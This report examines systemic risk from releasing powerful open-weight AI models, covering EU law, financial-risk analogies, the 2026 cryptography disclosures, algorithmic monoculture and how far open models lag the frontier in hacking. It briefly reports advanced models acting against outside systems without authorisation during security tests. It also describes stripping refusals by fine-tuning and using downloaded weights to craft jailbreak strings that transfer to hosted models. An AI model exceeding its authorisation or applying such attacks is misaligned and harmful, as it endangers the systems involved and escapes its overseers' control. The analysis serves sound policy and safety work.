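# Systemic risk from the unrestricted release of powerful general-purpose AI models, and the case for deployment standards and transparency duties

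## What is a model release, and when is a risk systemic?

A general-purpose AI model is one that can do many different tasks and that companies can build into many products. The best-known examples are the language models behind chatbots and coding assistants. To make one, a developer adjusts a very large set of numbers, in a long and costly training process, until the model predicts its training data well. The finished numbers are the model's weights. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, describe them as the parameters that determine how much each aspect of the input counts towards the output.

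A model's weights are a file. Anyone with a copy and computers large enough to run it can use the model without the developer's permission or knowledge. They can also fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on new data to change how it behaves. Fine-tuning costs far less than the original training, which the holder did not have to pay for.

Releasing a model means letting people outside the developer's staff use it. A developer can do this while keeping the model file or by handing the file over, and much of the argument about release depends on which it chooses.

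### Open-weight and open-source

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. Companies and journalists often call such models "open-source", which usually overstates what the developer has shared. The OECD article *AI openness* sorts the parts of a model into code, documentation and data, where data includes both the training data and the weights. A developer can publish or withhold each part separately.

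In software, open source means that anyone may read, change and share the code under a standard licence. In science, the term also implies that others can see the data and methods. The Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI keeps to those standards, but many "open" releases leave out the training data or part of the code, as Özcan and colleagues point out. Outsiders then cannot rebuild the model or check what went into it, but they can still run and retrain it because that requires only the weights. A developer can therefore give up nearly all control over a model without telling the public much about it.

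Licences restore only part of that control. Meta's licence for its open-weight models prohibited military use, but users in China allegedly used the models for military purposes anyway. Özcan and colleagues see this as a sign that what people can technically do with weights matters more than what the licence allows. A licence constrains an identifiable company with assets to lose, but it does little to stop someone who downloads the weights anonymously and intends to break the law.

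Open-weight models made up more than half of the commercially available foundation models (another name for general-purpose models) in 2025, according to the OECD. By mid-2025, Hugging Face, the main site where developers publish them, hosted more than 200,000 text-generation models, and some of the ten most downloaded were about 400 times larger than others in that group. Size is an imperfect guide to capability, but this range means that the label "open-weight" covers small models that worry almost nobody as well as models near the frontier, the highest level of capability that any existing model has reached. The dispute over systemic risk is about the models near the frontier.

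### From internal use to download

In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's thesis at Tsinghua University, Zhang (2026) places models on a spectrum from those a company uses only internally to those published in full, with weights, data and code. A developer that keeps a model internal can log every request, limit which staff can send requests, correct the model and switch it off.

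The next most open option is to give access to selected partners. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, did this with its Mythos model, which it kept from the public over cybersecurity concerns and offered through a restricted programme called Project Glasswing. A developer that does this depends on its partners' good conduct, but it knows who they are and can end their access as long as the model runs on servers it controls.

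The next form of release is a public hosted service, which anyone can reach through a website or an interface that lets other software send requests. Every request passes through the developer's or a provider's servers, so the developer can still watch how people use the model, block an account, update a safety filter for all users at once, or shut the service down. These powers are limited because a blocked user may open another account, and the developer sees the text the model produces but not what the user does with it.

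A developer that makes a model's weights downloadable loses all four powers at once. Zhang cites five properties that Kapoor and colleagues ascribed to open-weight models in 2024: broader access, easier customisation, the ability to adapt and run the model locally, and the developer's inability to rescind access or to monitor use. The benefits and the losses of control both arise because users have their own copy of the model. A hospital that runs a model on its own machines need not send patient records to an outside company, and the OECD lists such local use for sensitive data among the benefits. But the developer cannot see how the hospital, or a criminal, uses the model.

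Nobody can recall a model's weights once others have downloaded them. The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, distinguishes recall from withdrawal. In the definitions on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, withdrawing an AI system means preventing its further supply, while recalling one means getting it back from those who already have it, taking it out of service or disabling it. Both terms apply to AI systems, the products that companies build on models, but the distinction carries over to weights. A developer that deletes its file from Hugging Face has withdrawn it from that site, but it cannot recall the existing copies, which sit on machines it cannot reach or even list. Any holder can also upload the file again. Patching fails for a similar reason. The developer can publish a corrected version, and careful users will switch to it, but the people whose conduct prompted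 the correction have good reason to keep the old one.

The order in which a developer uses these channels therefore matters. A developer can begin with partners, move to a hosted service and publish the weights a year later if nothing has gone wrong, but it cannot go in the other direction. If it discovers a dangerous capability after a hosted release, it can fix or close the service, but once it has published the weights it can do little more than warn people.

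A model can be available through several channels at once, and the least restricted one sets the limit on control. For example, cloud companies host open-weight models made by others, so people can use these models without downloading them. If the host blocks a user, that user can still download the weights. Theft can also remove control over a model meant for internal use, because the developer has no more control over stolen copies of the weights than over downloaded ones.

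### Guardrails in the model and around it

A guardrail is any measure that stops a model from helping someone cause harm. Developers train some guardrails into the model, so that it refuses, for instance, to give instructions for making a weapon. Others are part of the service: filters on requests and answers, monitoring for suspicious patterns across many requests, identity checks, and the power to close accounts.

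Only the trained-in safeguards come with a download, because the refusals are part of the weights. The filters are separate software on the developer's servers, and employees do part of the monitoring, so neither comes with the file. A developer can publish filter software next to its weights, but the person running the model decides whether to switch it on. Zhang adds, citing Casper and colleagues, that a malicious holder of the weights can also fine-tune away the refusals.

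Unrestricted release means making a model available without limits on who may use it, or without effective limits on what they may use it for. A hosted model can meet this definition. Suppose a company offers a powerful model on its website, asks for no identification, runs no filters and keeps no logs. A person with harmful aims gets much the same help there as from a download. Hosting still has real advantages, since that person cannot alter the model and the company could quickly add guardrails or close the site, but access is unrestricted until the company acts. Conversely, a developer that publishes weights only after removing a dangerous capability has put some limit on what people can do with them, if the removal lasts.

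### One breach and one shared flaw

Systemic and non-systemic harms can look alike in a list of incidents. If a criminal uses an AI model to write a convincing email, obtains an employee's password and copies one company's customer records, the damage may be severe, but it is not systemic because it falls only on that company and its customers. Competitors can keep operating, and dissatisfied customers can move to them.

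Now suppose the criminal uses the model to find an unknown flaw in software that thousands of companies run. All of them are exposed to the same attack on the same day. The specialists who could repair the damage get calls from thousands of clients at once, and customers who want to switch to a competitor find that it runs the same software. An incident register would count this as several thousand similar breaches. That count doesn't show that the breaches have a common cause, happen at the same time, and leave the companies unable to take on one another's customers.

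In the economics paper *What Is Systemic Risk*, Kaufman and Scott (2003) define systemic risk as the risk of breakdowns in an entire system, rather than in individual parts, and they identify it by whether the parts tend to fail together. They also complain that people use the term differently, and find three meanings in the banking literature.

The first is a single large shock that hits most of the economy almost at once. The second is a chain reaction in which Bank A defaults on a payment to Bank B, the loss exceeds B's capital, B defaults on Bank C, and so on until some bank has enough capital to absorb the loss. The third can spread between banks that have no direct link. When one bank fails, depositors and investors pull their money out of all the others that hold similar assets before anyone has established which are sound. In the software case, the flaw is a shock to everyone who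 shares it. A chain reaction follows if the attacked firms can no longer serve the firms that rely on them, and the third meaning applies if the public stops trusting every company known to use the product.

Kaufman and Scott found little evidence in the American record up to 2003 that one bank's failure sets off a chain of others. When the Continental Illinois bank failed in 1984, nearly 2,300 other banks had deposits with it or had lent to it. The government protected all creditors, but a congressional study estimated that, without this protection, 27 banks would have become insolvent if the loss had been sixty cents on the dollar, more than ten times the actual figure, and none would have if it had been ten cents. When trouble did spread between banks, it reached almost only those with similar exposures to the same shock. This evidence comes from one sector in one country and predates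 the 2008 crisis, but it gives a reason to look at what organisations have in common before looking at what they owe each other.

After that crisis, the G20 governments asked for guidance on which institutions were systemically important. Staff of the International Monetary Fund, the Bank for International Settlements and the Financial Stability Board responded with *Guidance to Assess the Systemic Importance of Financial Institutions, Markets and Instruments* (2009), which defines a systemic event as a disruption to the flow of financial services that is caused by an impairment of the financial system and could seriously harm the real economy. By this definition, a collapse in the price of an asset can make many people poorer without being systemic, so long as financial services keep running. The guidance lists three criteria for systemic importance, which are size, connections to others,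 and whether anyone else could provide the same service after a failure. It also notes that institutions too small to matter individually can matter together if they get into distress at the same time.

According to the guidance, the parties involved tend to neglect such risks because each bank weighs its own risk against its own return and has little reason to count the damage its failure would do to everyone else. A developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights is in a similar position, since most of the harm from misuse would fall on people who are not its customers.

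Systemic risk, defined broadly enough to cover both finance and AI, is the risk that harm will spread among many people or organisations that depend on the same things, or affect them all at once.

### The definition in EU law

The AI Act defines systemic risk differently. Under Article 3(65), the risk must first be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". Article 3(64) defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models, so the law ties systemic risk to the frontier. How a model is released does not matter at this stage, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model applies however the provider places the model on the market.

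Second, the risk must have "a significant impact on the Union market". Third, that impact must be due to either the models' reach or negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. According to the European Commission's *Recital 111* page, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, a model may count as presenting systemic risks because of its high-impact capabilities or because its reach gives it a significant impact on the market. The negative effects can be actual or "reasonably foreseeable", so a risk can qualify before any harm occurs. The Commission's *Recital 110* page gives major accidents and disruptions of critical sectors as examples.

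The last condition is that the risk "can be propagated at scale across the value chain", which runs from the model's developer, through the companies that build products on it, to the people who use those products. This condition comes closest to the older idea of spread, because one defect in a widely used model could appear in every product that contains it.

The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a voluntary code that helps developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) comply with the Act, treats three features as essential to a systemic risk: its link to high-impact capabilities, its impact on the Union market and its potential to spread along the value chain. It also lists six contributing features. The risk may grow with a model's capabilities, grow with its reach, develop faster than countermeasures, set off chain reactions, be hard or impossible to reverse, or let a few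 actors cause disproportionate damage. The code specifies four risks that developers must consider: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of human control over a model.

The European definition covers a wider range of harms than the financial ones, but a narrower range of causes. An attack with a biological weapon could qualify even if no bank or network failed. Economists locate the danger in how the parts of a system connect, whereas the Act locates it in what a model can do, and the code treats a chain reaction as only a contributing feature. In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, an early draft, Hacker, Kasirzadeh and Edwards (2025) consider this focus on capability a mistake. They argue that a modest model used in many critical services may threaten a whole system, while a far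 more capable model that few organisations depend on may not. They also worry that the definition could exclude large-scale discrimination and systematic false answers from AI models, since neither is unique to the most advanced models.

The code partly answers this objection. Its list of possible sources of systemic risk includes the number of businesses and people using a model, the model's interactions with other AI systems, the developer's "release and distribution strategies" and how easily an adversary can remove the guardrails. A developer assessing a frontier model under the code therefore has to consider how it will release the model and who will depend on it. But these factors apply only after a model qualifies as one of the most advanced, and the European Commission says the code's safety chapter is relevant to a small number of providers.

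On a literal reading of Article 3(64), the bar rises whenever somebody builds a more capable model. An open-weight model that was at the frontier when it was released may therefore fall below the bar a year or two later, even though it is just as capable, more people have copies, more products contain it, and the developer still cannot take it back.

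## How can wide availability cause harm across a whole system?

A powerful model can be available to everyone and still cause only scattered harm. Wide availability could make the harm systemic by multiplying attacks, helping attackers find weaknesses that many organisations share, or putting the same faulty model inside many products. There is also an economic argument that developers will release models too freely because most of the damage falls on others.

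### More attackers and more attempts

The expected yearly harm from one kind of misuse is the product of four quantities:

H = N × a × p × d

The expected damage in a year is N × a × p × d, where N is the number of people who try, a is the number of attempts each makes in a year, p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and d is the average damage from a success. Suppose 1,000 criminals each make 10 attempts, 1% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $50,000. That gives 100 successes and $5 million of damage a year. A capable model that anyone can use cheaply raises N, because people without the skill to attack a company can now try. It also raises a, because software does the work of each attempt. If N and a both triple while p and d stay the same, the damage rises ninefold, to $45 million.

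This holds only if p and d stay the same, and they may not. Newcomers will tend to choose worse targets and make more mistakes, while defenders can use similar models to close the gaps that attackers look for. If the success rate in the example falls from 1% to 0.2%, nine times as many attempts cause $9 million of damage, which is less than double the original figure. An estimate of N must also exclude people who already had equally good tools.

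Officials expect the number of attacks to grow. Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, told G20 finance ministers in August 2026 that AI changes the speed, scale and economics of a cyber attack (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI-driven cyber attacks are now the top risk to the financial system*). The Five Eyes is an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Its cybersecurity agencies expect the hacking abilities of the most advanced restricted models to be broadly available within the year, whatever the developers do to withhold them, according to the computer security news site CyberScoop. The agencies cited no particular classified source, and their forecast is about access to these abilities and doesn't estimate how often attacks would succeed.

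A rise in attacks becomes a systemic risk when the attacks use up something that all the victims need, such as the time of specialists who repair networks. If 900 companies a year suffer separate frauds instead of 100, society is poorer, but insurers can price the risk and the other companies carry on. But a repair team that can handle 500 cases a year copes with 400, while at 900 it falls further behind every month. Software maintenance has a similar limit. *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has warned of operational risks for organisations that cannot keep pace with a faster cycle of security updates.

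The number of attempts also matters when a single success could hurt a whole system. If each attempt has a probability p of succeeding, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 1%, ten attempts give a chance of about 10%, a hundred give 63%, and a thousand make success almost certain. The formula assumes that the attempts are independent, but attempts by people using the same model may not be. If a thousand people follow the same wrong instructions, they will all fail in the same way.

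### Many organisations with the same weakness

Most organisations use the same few operating systems, web servers and encryption standards. A flaw in one of them can expose many organisations at once, which changes the risk even when the average number of breaches stays the same.

If 1,000 organisations each have a 1% chance of a breach in a given year, the expected number of breaches is 1,000 × 0.01 = 10. If the breaches are independent, the variance is 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 9.9, and the standard deviation, which measures how far the yearly total typically falls from the average, is about 3. The total will then be between 4 and 16 in nearly every year.

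Now suppose the only danger is a flaw in a product that all 1,000 use, with a 1% chance each year that someone exploits it against all of them. Each organisation still faces a 1% risk, and the expected number of breaches is still 10. But the actual number is either 0 or 1,000. The variance is 0.01 × 0.99 × 1,000² = 9,900, so the standard deviation is about 100.

Real cases lie between these two. If ρ is the correlation between breaches at any two organisations, the variance of the total number of breaches is np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ], where n is the number of organisations and p is the probability of a breach at each. Because n is large, even a small correlation greatly increases the variance.

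| Correlation between any two breaches | Expected breaches per year | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 10 | 3.1 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 10.4 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 31.6 |
| 1 (one common cause) | 10 | 99.5 |

A register of past breaches is a poor guide to the risk from a shared flaw. The organisations with the flaw would have no breaches in 99 years out of 100, and there is about a 90% chance that they would go ten years without one. Someone comparing the two groups after a decade would probably conclude that the organisations with the shared flaw were safer.

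Breaches can do more damage when they happen together, even if the average number per year stays the same. Suppose 1,000 organisations each have a 1% chance of being breached in a given year, and specialists can help 20 of them a year. A breach causes 1 unit of damage with their help and 5 without it. If the breaches are independent, almost every victim gets help, and the expected damage is about 10 units a year. If all 1,000 organisations are breached together, 20 get help and 980 do not, so the damage is 20 + 4,900 = 4,920 units. With a 1% chance of that happening each year, the expected damage is about 49 units a year, nearly five times as much.

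One flaw usually does less damage than the extreme case assumes. Organisations run different versions of the same product and configure them differently, and an attacker has limited time to exploit them all. Sharing can also make each organisation safer, because more experts examine a widely used product than one a company wrote for itself. If a shared product cuts each organisation's yearly risk from 1% to 0.1%, the expected number of breaches falls from 10 to 1, although the standard deviation, at about 32, is still ten times that of the independent case. Most organisations would sensibly accept that trade-off, so they remain exposed to the same flaws.

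A flaw in a shared product exposes everyone who uses it to a single attack, though a single correction can also protect them all. This was true before AI. A widely available model gives more people a chance of finding the flaw, and some of them will be defenders. Much then depends on who finds it first and how long the correction takes, and so on how soon a capability becomes freely downloadable after it first appears.

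### The cryptography disclosures of 2026

Online banking, messaging and software updates all depend on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages secret and proves who sent them. They share a small number of standard methods, each of which relies on a mathematical problem that nobody knows how to solve in a reasonable time. RSA, one of the most widely used, would fail if someone found a fast way to recover two large prime numbers from their product.

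A large quantum computer, which would use quantum physics to solve certain problems far faster than ordinary computers, could break RSA and similar cryptographic methods. No such machine exists yet, but governments and companies have begun moving to post-quantum cryptography, which relies on problems that should be hard for both quantum and ordinary computers. Two of the new American standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, are based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

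In July 2026 Anthropic published attacks it had developed with its Mythos Preview model. One was against HAWK, a lattice-based digital signature method that the American standards body NIST was still reviewing. CyberScoop reports that the attack halved HAWK's effective key strength but affected no software then in use. Anthropic had told HAWK's designers in June.

In November a much larger claim spread, that an AI company had found a fast way to factor large numbers. Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing expert at the University of Texas, wrote on his blog on 24 November that he had heard many such rumours but did not know how far to believe them. He later struck the comment out. On 28 November an app developer posted that one of the leading AI companies had broken RSA, and Elon Musk replied that he had heard the same from several people. The companies said nothing. Ciaran Martin, formerly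 of the NCSC, called the situation "a clown show" because of that silence, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies*.

On 30 November Anthropic released four papers, none of which concerned RSA. One described new methods, found by an internal research version of Claude, for attacking the ML-KEM and ML-DSA standards with a quantum computer. The results in the other three supported the security of lattice-based encryption. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a new panel of outside cryptographers, had seen the results in advance. Martin (2026) explains in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that the panel found the papers gave ordinary computers no new way to break the widely used lattice methods. Even against the standards' lowest security levels, the quantum attack would need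 far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations, which no conceivable machine could perform.

The panel called this an initial assessment and expected researchers to make the attack more efficient. No human mathematician had independently checked the proofs when Anthropic published them. Anthropic had also written them in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify each step, but only AI models had compared the Lean statements with the claims in the papers. Anthropic said the results had no practical consequences for today's systems, although they lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices.

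A second, more serious disclosure followed two days later. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which sets security rules for the most sensitive American government networks, issued a joint statement with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Office of the National Cyber Director. According to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, the three bodies said that AI companies had told the government about new findings affecting the security of "some cryptographic systems currently in use", and that these findings "do not present an immediate and widespread threat to that cryptography".

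On the same day, the NSA separately urged the owners, operators and suppliers of those sensitive networks to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. It told them to find and remove several unapproved methods, including some that commonly protect websites, software signatures and cryptocurrencies. For systems that cannot move yet, it suggested larger versions of established methods, such as 3,072-bit RSA, as a stopgap. It left the lattice-based standards unchanged. The list of methods to remove is weak evidence about the secret discovery, because those methods were already unapproved for such networks and the NSA did not say that anyone had broken them. The *Futurism* headline *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols* (Tangermann, 2026) therefore claims more than the agencies did.

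Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and other companies supported the government's advice in their own statement and said they were helping organisations and governments make the change across the internet, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. They did not announce that any method now in use had been broken.

An American official said the NSA's warning concerned a different discovery from the one Anthropic had published, according to a *Wall Street Journal* story carried by Hindustan Times (*NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*). British officials confirmed this on 3 December. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, told journalists that the discovery was new and valid and affected algorithms now in use. His agency had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels. He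 said there was no immediate threat and that he did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

Sabin (2026) notes in *NSA urges immediate shift to safer, new encryption* that the NSA named neither the companies nor the algorithms. Whitehouse would not say whether an attacker would need a quantum computer. Nobody has published how much the discovery weakens the affected methods or what an attack would cost, and without those facts outsiders cannot check the official assurance. The assurance is compatible with the NSA's urgency, though, because spies can copy encrypted data today and keep it until they can read it. The NSA said that adversaries were already collecting data for this purpose. A weakness that nobody can exploit yet may still expose today's messages, and changing the encryption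 later will not protect copies already taken.

Before its public warning, the NSA reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their work on cryptography and to do any further work in a small, separate team in close contact with the agency. *NSA bat OpenAI und Anthropic um Forschungspause* (Cornelißen, 2026) summarises the *New York Times* report of this request. The *Financial Times* also reported it, but neither the NSA nor the companies have confirmed or denied it. *The Information* reported that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had told his staff to stop using the company's models to attack encryption because a major breakthrough could "melt the internet". The Standard's *AI math breakthroughs raise fears of cracking encryption* brought that report to a wider public.

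No open release caused any of these events. Anthropic used unreleased models, and the companies reported the undisclosed discovery to the government privately. The events are an example of common exposure. About 70% of the browser traffic that reaches Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, now relies on ML-KEM. If ML-KEM were the only protection for this traffic, a practical attack on the standard would put all of it at risk.

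It usually is not, because most of this traffic also uses an older method that is secure against today's computers. The review panel recommended combining methods based on different mathematics. If each method had a 1% chance of failing and the failures were independent, the chance of both failing would be 0.01%. The benefit is smaller if the same mathematical advance could break both. ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* reports that Vadim Lyubashevsky, a cryptographer at IBM and a member of the panel, also advised organisations to make their algorithms easy to replace, but warned that premature changes could do more harm than good.

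The time it takes to replace a broken method varies greatly. Whitehouse said that users of reputable online services and of devices with automatic updates would get the stronger protection without doing anything. Equipment with built-in cryptography may keep the same cryptography for its whole working life. The American government has given its agencies until 2035 to finish the move, with deadlines in 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems. Cloudflare has brought its target forward to 2027.

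The case also suggests what unrestricted release could change. A company that finds a weakness can tell the government, wait and limit who knows, as the companies apparently did here. If a model that anyone could download made the same discovery, the finder might be a criminal or a foreign intelligence service with no wish to report it. This is an inference, since nobody has shown that an open-weight model can do such work. Secrecy inside a company doesn't remove the risk either, because someone could steal the finding, which may fit in a few pages. The company could not recall it after that, just as a developer cannot recall published weights.

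Fear can also spread without an attack. In November, alarm about RSA spread before anyone had established whether anything was wrong with it, as fear did in the bank runs that Kaufman and Scott described.

### Products that inherit a model's flaws

Companies build many products on the same few AI models, which exposes those products to the same flaws. If a model misreads a certain kind of contract or follows instructions hidden in a web page, products built on it may all do the same. Computer scientists call this dependence algorithmic monoculture, after the farming practice of planting a single crop, which one disease can destroy.

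*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that reliance on a shared algorithm can cause harm even when the algorithm does not fail. In the paper's model, two firms choose between job candidates, and each can use either its own evaluators or an algorithm available to both. The algorithm is more accurate than either firm's evaluators, so each firm does better by adopting it. Yet the two firms together can end up with worse hires, because the second firm no longer independently assesses people whom the algorithm has misjudged. This mathematical result holds under certain conditions, and it does not establish how common those conditions are.

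Bommasani, Creel, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, tested for this effect by comparing how often every system fails the same person with how often that would happen if the systems failed independently. Suppose three employers each wrongly reject 10% of good applicants. All three would reject the same good applicant in 0.1% of cases if their errors were independent, but in 10% of cases, a hundred times as often, if they used identical systems. In the experiments, sharing training data reliably made failures fall more heavily on the same people. Sharing a general-purpose model gave mixed results, depending on how the researchers adapted the model to each task.

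Later evidence suggests that buying models from different developers gives less protection than buyers might expect. Kim, Garg, Peng and colleagues examined more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models guessing at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time. Models from the same developer or with the same design made more similar errors, but so did larger and more accurate models from different developers. A bank that uses a second company's model to check the first may therefore get a weaker check than it expects. The errors studied came from tests and a simulated hiring task, and a live service can fail for other reasons.

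Attackers can exploit similarities between models. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang, Carlini and colleagues (2023) used the weights of open models to search automatically for strings of text that made the models comply with harmful requests. Some of the strings also worked on hosted models whose weights the researchers did not have, though success rates varied widely between those models. Developers have since changed their models and filters, so the 2023 rates are a poor guide to current products. The method still shows how someone could use a downloaded model to prepare an attack on other models without any developer seeing the preparation.

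Open release does not necessarily produce more monoculture than hosting does. If thousands of businesses use one hosted model, a single outage or bad update affects all of them on the same day. Businesses that run their own copies of an open-weight model avoid that shared failure, and they can modify their copies in different ways. But a correction reaches every customer of a hosted model at once, while some of the separate copies will never get it. In both cases, the number of services that depend on the model matters, as Hacker and colleagues argued when they objected to defining systemic risk by capability.

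### Who gains and who pays

A developer that releases a model may gain customers, reputation or influence over what other companies build, while the victims of misuse bear most of the damage. Economists call such damage to outsiders an externality. A developer that weighs only its own gains and losses will accept more risk than society would. The guidance by the IMF, the BIS and the FSB describes the same problem in banks.

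Suppose releasing a model is worth $50 million to its developer, with expected costs of $5 million to the developer and $200 million to everyone else. The developer expects a net gain of $45 million, so it releases the model. If outsiders gain $100 million from using it, the total benefit is $150 million and the total expected cost is $205 million, leaving society as a whole with an expected loss of $55 million.

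However, the benefits of an open model also fall largely on others. If the outsiders' gain in the example is $300 million, release leaves society $145 million better off. If the developer's own gain is $3 million, it will withhold the model because its own expected loss is $5 million, even though release would have left society $98 million better off (303 − 205). The externality argument is therefore a reason not to leave the decision to the developer's own interest. Judging whether a particular release is harmful also requires estimates of both the damage and the benefits to others.

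Developers bear some of the consequences through lawsuits, lost customers and pressure from governments. Anthropic made an early disclosure to outside cryptographers, and its chief executive said it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to tighten security. These actions suggest that such pressures, or the company's own principles, have some effect. But Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in October that such safety work should not be completely voluntary. Because Anthropic hosts its models, it may also gain from rules that burden its competitors, so he has a stake in the question.

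Potential victims also create externalities, which rules for developers alone would not correct. A bank that delays replacing its encryption saves money now but puts its customers and the banks it deals with at risk. The NCSC has not changed its timetable for replacing encryption, but Whitehouse said that some organisations treated the deadlines as more optional than the agency had intended.

### Warnings from financial authorities

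Finance depends heavily on shared technology, and its supervisors have given some of the clearest warnings about simultaneous failure. Bailey also chairs the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which the G20 created after the 2008 crisis to monitor risks that could cross borders. In his August 2026 letter to the G20, he called the cyber risk from frontier AI the "most immediate concern" for the global financial system. He asked financial institutions and technology providers to prepare for disruption that hits several firms at once or reaches them through technology they share, which is the common-cause case in the calculation above.

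Martin Moloney, deputy secretary general of the FSB, said on 3 December that it was not clear how regulators would develop the tools they need to protect banks against rapid advances in hacking and decryption. He doubted that making banks hold more capital was the right answer, according to CNA's *Global finance watchdogs struggle to mitigate growing cyber risks, official warns*. Capital absorbs financial losses, but it does not restart a payment system or make stolen records secret again. Moloney also saw an obstacle to cooperation because governments treat these matters as national security and may disagree about what to do.

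National regulators have focused on preparation. Britain's financial regulator told banks on 1 December to draw up contingency plans in case advances in AI undermine their encryption. Two days later the Swiss regulator FINMA asked institutions to plan early for their move to quantum-safe encryption, citing its survey, which found that some firms had no concrete strategies.

Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), said at the Fund's annual meetings in October that the risks of AI might exceed its opportunities without safeguards. She favoured industry self-regulation with input from the main governments, as Business Standard's *AI risks may outweigh benefits without safeguards, warns IMF chief* (2026) reports. She was speaking about AI in general. The financial stability risk that the IMF had linked to AI that week was that the investment boom might end, in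 which case falling prices would hurt banks and investors even without a cyber attack.

These warnings are the judgements of officials who see confidential information, and they come without published estimates of probability or cost. They concern frontier AI as a whole. The FSB's strongest warning, Bailey's letter, followed incidents in which advanced models acted against outside systems without authorisation during security tests by OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute.

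## How long do defenders have before a capability is freely downloadable?

When a capability first appears in a hosted model, the developer can still filter requests and close accounts. Those controls stop mattering much once an open-weight model has the same capability. The time between the two events is the open-weight lag. Most measurements from 2026 put it between three and seven months, which is roughly how long defenders have to fix the weaknesses that the capability would let an attacker exploit.

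### The lag in general capability

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that the best open-weight models lagged the best models in the world by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. It compared them using its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into a single score. For each day, its researchers took the highest-scoring open-weight model available and measured the time since the most recent date on which the best model in the world was not significantly better. The open-weight models were 8 points behind, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

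The four-month figure uses a generous test of whether an open-weight model has caught up with an older one. Because the scores have margins of error, Epoch recalculated them many times from random resamples of the test results, and it counted the open-weight model as caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. When Epoch instead required the open-weight model's central score to be higher, the average lag rose to six months. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model released in April 2026, scored 151.6, which is above GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) but below Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). On the stricter test, it was therefore at least five months behind at release.

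Epoch gives two reasons why the true gap may be larger. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public ones. The leading companies also keep some of their best models to themselves, so the comparison leaves those models out. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* estimates that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also notes that private tests may overstate it, because the people running them often reach open models through third-party services, which may degrade the models' performance.

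It is unclear whether the general lag is shrinking. Epoch's earlier average, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months, slightly less than its 2026 figure. But the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) described a gap that had narrowed over two years to between four and eight months.

### The lag in hacking ability

An average over many subjects is a poor guide to how soon people can download one dangerous skill. For cyber attacks, the most detailed measurement is AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026. AISI found that two Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, were four to seven months behind comparable hosted models. It had earlier measured a gap of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

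AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that need a decade of security experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well on these as the best models of four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one from five months earlier. The second was a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in this test as a model nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a seven-month-old model that was not at the frontier when it was released, so the headline range understates how far behind it was on this test.

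AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has few such networks. It thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it made no special effort to get the best performance from them. It also warns against drawing conclusions about any capability other than hacking.

Kimi K3, from another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, was much further behind the leading American models at hacking than at web design. Moonshot launched it on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. Within a day of its launch, it had overtaken Anthropic's best public model on a leaderboard for designing web pages, according to The Wire China. AISI and the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested its hacking ability on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web code. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24%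 for GLM-5.2, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The leading American models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, running an attacker's own code on the target, while the best models did so for about 20 of the 41 flaws.

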